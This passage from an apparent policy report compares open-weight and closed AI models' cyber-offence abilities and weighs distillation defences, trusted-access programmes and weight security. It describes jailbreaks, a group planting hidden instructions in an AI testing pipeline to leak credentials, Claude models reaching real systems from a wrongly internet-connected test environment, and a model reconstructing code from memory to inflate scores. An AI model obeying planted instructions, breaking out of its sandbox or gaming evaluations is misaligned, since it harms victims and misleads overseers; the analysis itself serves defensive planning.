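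*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) went further and trained the teacher to keep its abilities while its students' performance collapsed. One student scored 8.8 percent on a five-choice common-sense test, where guessing would score 20 percent. Any competent laboratory would notice damage this severe and throw the data away. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that the Chinese companies already check the quality of the data they collect to detect such measures.

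Whether a defence works also depends on how many requests and different prompts the attacker can send. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) varied both and found that these assumptions could change whether the same defence was judged to work. A result against a student model trained on a few thousand examples is therefore weak evidence of how the defence would perform against a company with 151 million exchanges.

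The agencies nevertheless recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, which is risky when the suspicion is wrong. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million sessions a day, the first detector's false alarms would lead the provider to alter answers in about 10,000 innocent sessions daily. A customer who is blocked by mistake can complain, but one who gets a subtly worse answer may never find out, and may put it into a medical system or a bank's software. It would be much safer to change only the visible reasoning and leave the answer correct.

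Linking accounts is probably the most useful defence, because it lets a provider act against a whole organisation at once. Anthropic can also require suspicious users to prove their identity. Honest people who use a VPN or travel often will then face more checks, and some will lose access because they can't or won't hand over documents.

Even perfect identity checks wouldn't stop a company from buying a model's answers secondhand. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The people asking the questions may have been ordinary programmers who didn't know they were helping to train a competitor's model.

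Distillers also switch to models with weaker protection. Zhipu gave up collecting hacking skills from Fable because of its safeguards, and moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. Strong protection on one model can send distillers to a slightly less capable one, even at the same company. The agencies want providers, cloud companies and resellers to compare their records, which would help catch campaigns spread across several services.

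Lambert thinks that preventing distillation completely is almost impossible while companies sell access through APIs. A company could instead offer a model only inside its own products, or only to selected customers. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is publicly available. But a company that restricted every strong model this way would lose most of the customers who pay for their development.

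## How near-frontier open-weight models change the balance

A company that restricts its own strongest models can't stop other developers from publishing theirs, so how much harm it prevents depends partly on how good the open-weight models are. The capability gap is the difference between the best open-weight model and the best closed one, which researchers measure in months or benchmark points.

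### Measuring the gap

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of months between its release and that of the first closed model to score as high on a combined index of hard benchmarks. By this method GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) published in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind. It scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. An attacker has to wait out the lag to get a free equivalent of a closed model, and in the meantime the free model is weaker by the gap in scores, here 9 points.

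The gap measured on the day an open model is released grows until a better open model comes out. If an open model is six months behind the frontier at release and nobody publishes a better one for four months, attackers who rely on free models end up ten months behind.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses a combined index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, to estimate an average gap of four months since January 2026, up from three in October 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs separate tests. It placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May (CAISI, 2026) and published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in July (CAISI, 2026). For hacking in particular, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models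 on Cyber?*, and Barry made a newer estimate for Epoch in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Source | Open model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Average of the best open models | General | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
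| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Nearly 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

These numbers show no clear trend. Epoch's general gap grew by a month, while AISI's cyber gap shrank from the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking than in other work, so the cyber gap isn't always the larger one. Six months seems a fair working figure for the cyber gap in late 2026, though four or eight would also be defensible.

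Even a single estimate is imprecise. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159. GPT-5.5 came out three days later and scored 158.2, which is within that range. The average gap of 8 points is also about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch's four-month estimate is shorter because other closed models scored between those two in the meantime.

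### Why the gap differs by task

Open models seem to fall further behind the longer an attack lasts. In one of UK AISI's tests, models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it in six and seven out of ten.

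Nobody defends the simulated network, so all of these models would probably do worse against a well-run company. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of its plan. A skilled attacker could step in to help when an agent loses track, so the gap may be smaller for people who direct their agents closely.

The joint evaluation found an even larger difference in building exploits, the programs that turn a software flaw into an attack. It used 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41, while Kimi K3 never did. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that, counting partial progress, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent and the American models 76.2 percent.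 The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, or training on another model's answers, as a possible reason. That would make sense, because a company can't easily collect answers that a closed model's safeguards block.

Much of that difference disappeared within weeks. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August and published the weights about two weeks later. In a study for Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier and given only to selected defenders. They found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits on its own. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the counts as 50 successes in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

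GLM-5.3 was less impressive on longer attacks. The security research firm Irregular tested it on 13 scenarios that each required several dependent stages. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for any open-weight model. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, which came out eight months before GLM-5.3.

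Irregular also found a reason to distrust some of the scores. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80 percent of the successful runs it examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which could help it spot the changes. Closed models did this too, so it may not distort the gap much, but the scores overstate how well every model finds flaws in code it has never seen.

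The security company AISLE found that small open models could identify several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised for Mythos Preview. Confirming a flaw is easier than finding it, which is the main objection to inferring that there was hardly any gap between these models and Mythos Preview. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which is vulnerable, and a small model recognises the vulnerable one but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the safe ones. The model would succeed if shown only the vulnerable function, but scanning the whole program would also produce about 100 false alarms that somebody would have to check.

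AISLE's result is still useful evidence, because an attacker can build software around a cheap model to do the searching and checking. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that AISLE later claimed its own agent system outperformed Mythos in several tests. The gap in capability between two attackers therefore depends on their scaffolding as well as their models.

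### What an attacker gains in months

An attacker's marginal gain from a model is what it lets them do that the next best available model doesn't. If an open-weight model can do everything the attacker wants, they gain nothing by stealing a closed model's weights or getting an account to use it. As the gap between open-weight and closed models narrows, both weight security and account safeguards should therefore prevent less harm.

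A thief's advantage lasts for the gap minus the model's age and the set-up time, for which the table again allows one month.

| What the thief copies | Advantage with a six-month gap | With a three-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| A model three months before its release | 8 months | 5 months |
| A model on its release day | 5 months | 2 months |
| A model released three months ago | 2 months | None |
| A model released a year ago | None | None |

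Free models overtook a year-old stolen model six months ago if they trail the frontier by six months, or nine months ago if they trail by three. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. A thief with a year-old copy of a huge model might therefore be worse off than someone who downloads a free one, because the thief could be paying about $100 an hour for servers to get what other people run at home.

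An account holder can switch to each new model, so their lead over someone using a free model is about as long as the gap between frontier and open-weight models, whether that is six months or three.

A narrower gap between frontier and open-weight models takes away a larger share of the thief's advantage than of the account holder's. Suppose we score a one-month lead held for one month as one point. With a six-month gap, a thief who steals the weights on release day starts five months ahead and loses that lead over five months, for a total of 12.5 points. A three-month gap cuts the total by 84 percent, to 2 points. For an attacker who keeps an account for a year, the same change cuts the total by half, from 72 points to 36. These totals don't show that accounts are better overall, because the thief can use the model without safeguards, while the account holder has to get around them all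 year.

### Whether a few months matter

The weakest part of that calculation is that its points treat every month of progress as equally valuable. Three months around a large jump in ability may be worth more to an attacker than a year in which models improve slowly. According to AISI, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen since it began testing in 2023. In July, Kimi K3 still couldn't complete a single exploit on the joint test, so an attacker with a stolen copy of Mythos Preview would have had several months with an ability that nobody could download.

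Defenders can also use that time to find and fix vulnerabilities. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A thief who had copied the model in April could have looked for the same flaws before anyone fixed them. Protecting the weights for those months was therefore quite valuable, even though a free model with similar abilities was coming.

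Finding flaws doesn't protect users until they install the fixes, and open models have made the delay more dangerous. Developers of open-source software often publish the corrected code before the update reaches users, and an attacker can compare the old and new code to work out what was wrong. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A victim would have to click only once. That price is at the top of RAND's budget for a hobbyist. An undisclosed flaw costs at least $10,000, though it works for longer. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview, an earlier closed model, built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches. Anybody can now try this with GLM-5.3, which is free to download.

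### Free models still cost money

Someone has to pay for the chips that run an open-weight model. AISI reports that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attack on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But an attacker who pays those prices is using another company's servers and has an account there. That company may monitor its customers less closely than Anthropic does, but it can still see the requests.

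An attacker who wants complete privacy needs their own hardware, and the largest open models require as much hardware as a stolen model would. Kimi K3's licence wouldn't stop such an attacker, because its commercial conditions don't apply to internal use, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, and a criminal would ignore them anyway. Smaller models are much cheaper to run. In *a year to fix security*, the blogger jyn thinks anyone with some savings could run the smaller GLM-5.3-flash day and night.

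Running even a small open model costs more than using a stolen API key, because the key's owner pays for the computing. Some criminals may therefore stay on closed models more because stolen access is cheap than because those models are more capable.

### Which models attackers use

Almost all the recorded cases involve closed models, but much of this is selection bias, because Anthropic and OpenAI can report only what happens on their own services. The logs that attackers left on exposed servers are better evidence because no provider selected them. OALABS and Gambit recovered two sets of these logs, and the attackers in both also used closed models.

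Attackers don't necessarily switch to open-weight models when those models match closed ones on a benchmark. The ransomware group Aur0ra used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in April and May 2026, when two open-weight models, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, already scored higher on Epoch's index. The hackers may not have known or cared, since their coding tool already came with Claude. Claude may also have been the better choice. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model from that April, did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on AISI's simulated company network, so a general index can be a poor guide to what works in an attack.

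A few reports suggest that attackers are using open models in real operations. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Dream found attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. "Open-source" may describe only the software around the model, so the model itself could have been closed. Google's John Hultquist also described intruders who ran their own models, presumably open-weight ones, on hijacked cloud servers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that people on Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could bypass GLM-5.2's refusals.

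In October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. According to Blanco's summary, Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is only weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because attackers need time to adopt a new tool and victims such as Hugging Face often can't tell which model attacked them.

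Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single difficult task limits most criminal work, so criminals don't need the most powerful model. A fairly good agent that they can run privately at every stage of an attack would help them more. If Saxe is right, some attackers will switch from closed to open-weight models while the open ones are still several months behind, because they value privacy more than the extra ability.

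### What a ban still prevents

When a provider bans an attacker who then switches to a weaker open-weight model, the misuse continues on that model. The ban prevents only the harm that the attacker can't do with the weaker model, plus any harm avoided because of the delay.

The test results give a rough idea of how much that could be. Suppose banned attackers would make 100 attempts at a long intrusion like AISI's simulated one. The best closed models would succeed in about 65 of them and Kimi K3 in 10, so if the attackers switched to Kimi K3, the ban would prevent 55 successes, or 85 percent. If they only wanted to build exploits and switched from Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3, the ban would prevent 6 of 56 successes, or about 11 percent.

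The first number overstates what a ban achieves, because UK AISI and CAISI turned off the closed models' system-level safeguards for their tests. An ordinary account holder gets less out of the same model, so a ban takes less away. The first number will also fall as open models improve at long attacks, and GLM-5.3 may already have lowered it. But it probably won't fall as low as the second number soon, because the ability to sustain a long attack seems harder to copy than a single skill.

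None of the banned attackers in the published cases is known to have switched to an open-weight model. The operator of the covert virology platform was back on Claude within days, and Alibaba moved to another pool of accounts. But a provider couldn't distinguish an attacker who switched to an open-weight model from one who gave up after being banned, since neither would return.

When attackers move to open-weight models, the provider also loses sight of them and can no longer warn their victims. Account monitoring is therefore useful for warning victims as well as for banning attackers, though the chance to give warnings isn't a good reason to leave a known attacker's account open.

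### The case for and against open weights

Defenders use open models too. According to Axios, Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in Linux, and that over 1,000 of the total are critical or high in severity. The company also offers to scan open-source projects for bugs. Baptista and Chen report that the company argues small security teams should have advanced tools, not only the customers of a few closed-model companies. Hugging Face's experience supports this argument, since it had to use GLM-5.2 when the safeguards on commercial models blocked its investigation.

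AISI lists other benefits of open weights. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient data to anyone, and no supplier can change or withdraw a model the hospital depends on. Outside researchers can study the weights directly, which some safety research requires.

The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that the developer permanently gives up control over some safeguards. CBS News reported in October 2026 that open-weight models are easier to manipulate and can lack oversight. Z.ai had added request screening, monitoring and trained refusals to GLM-5.3, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the screening or monitoring. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests, and the same techniques failed against protected Claude models. Anthropic sells Claude in competition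 with GLM-5.3, but Irregular's test is consistent with these results, since GLM-5.3 refused none of its tasks.

People also disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. Delangue is probably right about large software projects, which can fix a flaw once for all their users, but the critic is probably right about hospitals. Much of the harm is therefore likely to fall on organisations that are slow to install updates.

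Zhipu and Moonshot will publish their models whatever any single laboratory decides. A laboratory can still check what the newest open models can do and stop spending effort on protections that no longer prevent much. If GLM-5.3 does a task just as well as the laboratory's own model, a strict classifier for that task will still annoy penetration testers, but the attackers it blocks can use GLM-5.3 instead. The same classifier is much more useful against long intrusions, where open models still fail most of the time.

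### Which weights are worth guarding

Old weights lose most of their value to a thief once an open model can do the same work. A laboratory could then move a year-old model to cheaper security and spend the savings elsewhere. It should first compare the two models on dangerous tasks, because an open model that scores higher on a general index may still be worse at long attacks. The old weights might also reveal design ideas that the laboratory still uses, which matters more to a rival company than to a criminal.

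Unreleased models become the main target for thieves. When open-weight models trail the frontier by three months instead of six, a thief who copies a model on release day loses 60 percent of its useful life, but one who copies it three months before release loses less than 40 percent. Thieves also can't use an unreleased model through a public account, which would be easier than stealing it. Criminals already seem to recognize the value of unreleased models, judging by GTG-50020's failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model.

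When a laboratory holds back a dangerous model so that defenders can prepare, thieves also have longer to steal it while it is most valuable. Researchers are often still testing and changing such a model, so more people may need access to its weights than after launch. If a laboratory can raise security on only some of its machines, it should probably start with those that hold its unreleased models.

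## Deciding who may use the strongest models

A lab that has trained a dangerous model can choose among four levels of access, all of which Anthropic used in 2026. It can release the model to everyone with strong safeguards, offer a less restricted version to vetted customers, share it with a few partners, or keep it for its own staff.

| Choice | Example | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| General release with safeguards | Claude Fable 5 | Any customer |
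| Less restricted version for checked users | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Approved organisations and individuals |
| Small circle of partners | Claude Mythos Preview | About 150 organisations |
| Internal use only | "Model 2" | Anthropic's staff |

General release relies most heavily on safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said at the launch in June that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. It had also offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on almost any request. More than 1,000 hours of testing had found none.

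After a jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls, Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5. The suspension left approved defenders without access to Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that both models returned on 1 July and that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks the jailbreak technique in over 99 percent of cases.

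Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to its Mythos models through Project Glasswing. The programme began in April with Mythos Preview and about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot. Anthropic later let them upgrade to Mythos 5 and added partners in consultation with the US government. Everyone else had to wait for a version with safeguards.

Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) suggests that Model 2 may be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors.

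Employees have accounts too, so they could misuse a model even if it is kept internal. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's own report, says that one monitor checks only 0.2 percent of one category of internal tool-use traffic. If an employee made 100 harmful requests of that kind and the monitor sampled at random, it would have about an 18 percent chance of checking at least one.

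### What applicants have to show

Most security professionals who want fewer restrictions now have to apply for trusted access, which providers grant only after checking a user's identity and purpose. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
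| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs proof of its work, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, although Glasswing members move into that tier without a new review for current models.

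Anthropic also asks about the applicant's security, because an approved account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. Red Team applicants must run background checks and use phishing-resistant logins and devices the organisation controls. API keys for Defense Access currently expire within seven days, and Anthropic will stop allowing them on 15 December. Under the seven-day limit, the ShinyHunters affiliate who used one stolen key for three weeks would have lost access within a week, unless the affiliate could also steal the replacement key.

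OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, launched in May and gained two tiers, Blue and Red, in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Blue reduces refusals for defensive work on some of OpenAI's general models, but OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra unless the customer has Red. Red is for organisations that test systems by attacking them, and includes GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval. Customers who use it through the API must also, by default, connect from network addresses on an approved list, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

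Individuals can apply only for Blue. They need a paid plan and a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also checks their government ID.

Approval doesn't remove every safeguard in either programme. For example, Anthropic prohibits extortion and attacks that knock services offline even in its highest tier.

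### What data the providers keep

Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days, then deletes it automatically unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Anthropic says that it won't train on this data and that it logs each time a staff member looks at it.

The verification programme also requires data retention, but organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme for internal work without Anthropic storing their requests. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

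OpenAI's approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, which is a separate permission. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* describes a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff see the content. GPT-6 Cyber customers who want zero retention generally have to use it. If the system works well, it would make up for much of the monitoring lost under zero-retention contracts, though a human investigator would still have little to read.

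Retaining requests also creates a risk. A month of a testing firm's requests may describe flaws its clients haven't fixed yet, which would be valuable to anyone who broke into the provider. Customers who control their own storage avoid putting all that material in one place, but they have to protect it themselves.

### One model under two names

Fable and Mythos are the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) called them "the same underlying model" in November, and the company had described version 5 the same way in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes "two configurations" of one model with different levels of safeguards. The blog commentary on the risk report says explicitly that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights.

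A thief who copied the weights of Fable, the public model, would therefore also have Mythos, the restricted one. If the weights are identical, Fable's additional refusals must come from something else, mainly the classifiers, which are not copied with the weights. The thief would not need to train away those refusals to get what approved customers get.

This arrangement lets Anthropic train one model and change who gets which safeguards without training another. But it also prevents Anthropic from putting Mythos on a few heavily guarded servers and protecting Fable less strictly. In the earlier example, a provider that ran a model on 10,000 GPUs had 625 working copies. If its approved customers needed only 160 GPUs, a model reserved for them would have ten copies. Once the public version uses the same weights, the provider has to protect all 635 copies as strictly as the restricted model,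 including any that run in other companies' data centres.

OpenAI lists its Cyber models separately, so someone who stole an ordinary GPT-6 model might not get all of GPT-6 Cyber's capabilities. They would probably still get many of them, because OpenAI also gives Red customers its general models with fewer refusals.

Tighter account safeguards also raise the value of stealing the weights. According to the commentary, Anthropic expects the incentive for theft to grow as customer checks, limits on zero retention and defences against distillation close off the alternatives. The size of the effect depends on what attackers can download for free. In this invented example, each number shows how useful an option is to an attacker, with the unrestricted model set at 100.

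| Situation | Public account | Free model | Stolen copy | Gain from theft over the next best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light safeguards | 70 | 40 | 100 | 30 |
| Strict safeguards | 20 | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| Strict safeguards and a better free model | 20 | 85 | 100 | 15 |

In the second row, strict safeguards double an attacker's gain from stealing the weights. They don't change that gain in the third row, because an attacker with a free model that good wouldn't have used the account anyway. A laboratory should therefore improve its weight security before it tightens access to a model that is well ahead of the free ones.

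### A small circle is still a target

People who weren't approved to use Mythos Preview gained access to it within weeks. In April 2026 an outsider tipped Anthropic off about a few contractors at companies that label training data. The contractors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key and were using models that weren't part of their work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that this access was possible for several weeks, and that for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological misuse. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the gap the same day. The contractors didn't obtain any weights or customer data.

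The exposure lasted two weeks, or 336 hours, and the response took less than half a percent as long. Even an instant response would have made almost no difference. The company needed to notice the exposure sooner, but it found out only because somebody told it.

Also in April, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a group had been using Mythos Preview since its release. One member was an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where to find the model using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group reportedly hadn't used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems. This may well be the incident The Next Web described, but its article doesn't connect the two.

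The same contractor platforms had a much larger problem. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people used Claude through them with the biological classifiers switched off, in around 133 million exchanges. Outside suppliers had vetted these people, and Anthropic now thinks an attacker could probably have been hired. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so investigators later had to search the original transcripts.

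That search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring about what happened, but when a laboratory checks its customers carefully while its suppliers hire thousands of people to test its models, someone intending misuse can get access more easily by working for a supplier.

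GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking group that tried and failed to reach an unreleased Claude model, also went through suppliers. It hid instructions in material that an AI company's automated testing system processed, and the system exposed its credentials, including API keys for several providers. The group then reused the method on about thirty AI companies. Anthropic says other groups have also looked for restricted models through AI suppliers, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes.

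GTG-50020 also had ways around identity checks. It sent people to a fake verification page that passed their details on to the real one, then took over the session once they had completed the check. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone has done this to its programme, but trusted access gives criminals a reason to try. The physical security keys that OpenAI requires should help at login, because they respond only to the real site.

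Even careful partners become a weak point when there are enough of them. If each of the 150 Glasswing organisations filled the 25 places that the top tier now allows, 3,750 people could use the model. If each person had a one in 1,000 chance per year of misusing their access or losing it to an attacker, the chance of at least one such incident in a year would be about 98 percent. At one in 10,000, it would still be 31 percent. The laboratory could cancel the account each time, but it should plan for these incidents to happen.

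### What honest users lose

Strict safeguards affect many people who have done nothing wrong. On the hypothetical service with 10 million sessions a day, a 5 percent fallback rate would send up to 500,000 sessions to a weaker model, though only 100 were malicious. At launch, Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had made the safeguards stricter than ideal. Users are still much better off with an answer from a slightly weaker model than with no answer.

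Some of that strictness seems to have been unnecessary. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic says the model's safeguards are as strong as its predecessor's. If both claims are right, more than half of the earlier blocks added no protection.

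Defenders can lose access to models while responding to an attack. Commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's staff analyse the attack on their own company. Anthropic's Defense Access now covers that kind of work, so a company that had already joined would probably get more help today. A company that applied during an attack would wait about two days for an answer, and some of the intrusions described earlier were over in hours. Companies therefore need approval before an attack, and a small firm without security staff may not know to apply early.

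Independent researchers can't get the higher tiers, so a penetration tester who works alone has to apply as a firm to get Red Team Access. Without an accreditation or similar proof, the firm needs either a recent credit in its own name for finding a flaw, or at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old. An experienced tester who left a large company last spring could therefore be rejected for lacking these credentials, even if their former employer qualifies.

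Access also depends on an applicant's location and clients. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers whether somebody could force an applicant to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. These rules are a sensible precaution against access being diverted to others, but they also exclude some honest defenders because of where they work.

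The identity checks are intrusive, and some researchers who publish under pseudonyms will refuse to send an American company their passport and a photo of their face. Users can also lose approval through no fault of their own. OpenAI removed some individuals' Blue access after an error in its verification process and asked them to apply again, without promising to restore it.

By default, a security firm's approval covers only its own systems. Anthropic asks for a separate application for each service the firm sells to clients, and doesn't yet accept products that let clients give the model their own instructions. These rules prevent firms from reselling their access, but they also keep the model from many small businesses that rely on an outside firm for security.

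### Why providers ask who the user is

The providers respond to these complaints by saying they can't read intent from a technical request. Anthropic points out that the same queries can help a security professional or an attacker. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* makes a similar argument and says that asking for identification and a professional purpose reduces the risk.

The attackers whose logs OALABS and Gambit recovered described their work just as an honest security tester would, so a provider that looks only at the text of a request has to either refuse both or help both.

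Knowing who an applicant is gives a provider only partial evidence of what they intend. One ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the affiliate had broken into and extorted. Bug bounty hunters can apply for Defense Access, and this one might have looked like a good candidate. One of the students in GTG-10007 had been an intern at a security company. A provider would have learned little from background checks about what either person planned to do with an agent.

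OpenAI says it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse. They do make misuse riskier for the person responsible, because the provider can give the police a verified name and refuse that person's next application. An approved tester who turns to extortion then has to find another identity that will pass the checks, whereas someone using a stolen key can replace it the next morning.

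## Dividing the effort

Customer checks, classifiers and protection for the weights all draw on the same money and engineers. To divide these, a laboratory needs to know how much harm additional effort would prevent on each route, weight theft and misuse through accounts. Knowing which route is more dangerous isn't enough, because ten more engineers may change very little there.

### The procedure

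A laboratory can work this out in six steps:

1. List every model, including unreleased and retired ones. For each, record where the copies of the weights are, who can read them, who can use the model, and with which safeguards.
2. Estimate the yearly loss from theft and from account misuse under the present defences, by multiplying the chance of each kind of incident by the harm it would do.
3. Subtract the harm that attackers could do anyway with an open-weight model.
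4. Estimate how much of the remaining loss the next unit of effort would prevent on each route. A unit might be one engineer for a year.
5. Pay for worthwhile controls that reduce both losses.
6. Divide the rest so that the last unit prevents the same loss on each route. If it prevents more on one of them, move effort there.

The list in the first step is easy to get wrong. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic began a company-wide push in April to harden its defences but overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside companies run. In July Anthropic reported that Claude models, running without their usual cyber safeguards, had got into real computer systems from an outside company's test environment that was mistakenly connected to the internet. A list that covered only customers and servers would have left those tests out.

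In the second step, the laboratory should count harm to everyone. A ransomware attack on a hospital harms the hospital far more than the laboratory, so a laboratory that counts only its own losses will spend too little on both routes.

The third step can change the numbers a lot. Suppose a laboratory estimates the yearly loss from long intrusions through its accounts at 200 and the loss from exploit-building at 100. In the test results used earlier, attackers who switched to a free model lost 85 percent of their successes in long intrusions and 11 percent in exploit-building. The laboratory should therefore count only 170 for long intrusions and 11 for exploit-building.

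### The Gordon-Loeb model

For the fourth and sixth steps, economists have a standard starting point, which Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published in 2002. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, set it out with three fixed numbers: the chance p that an attack happens, the chance v that it succeeds against the present defences, and the loss ℓ if it does. Spending an extra amount z lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v), and each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The net benefit is the expected loss avoided minus the money spent:

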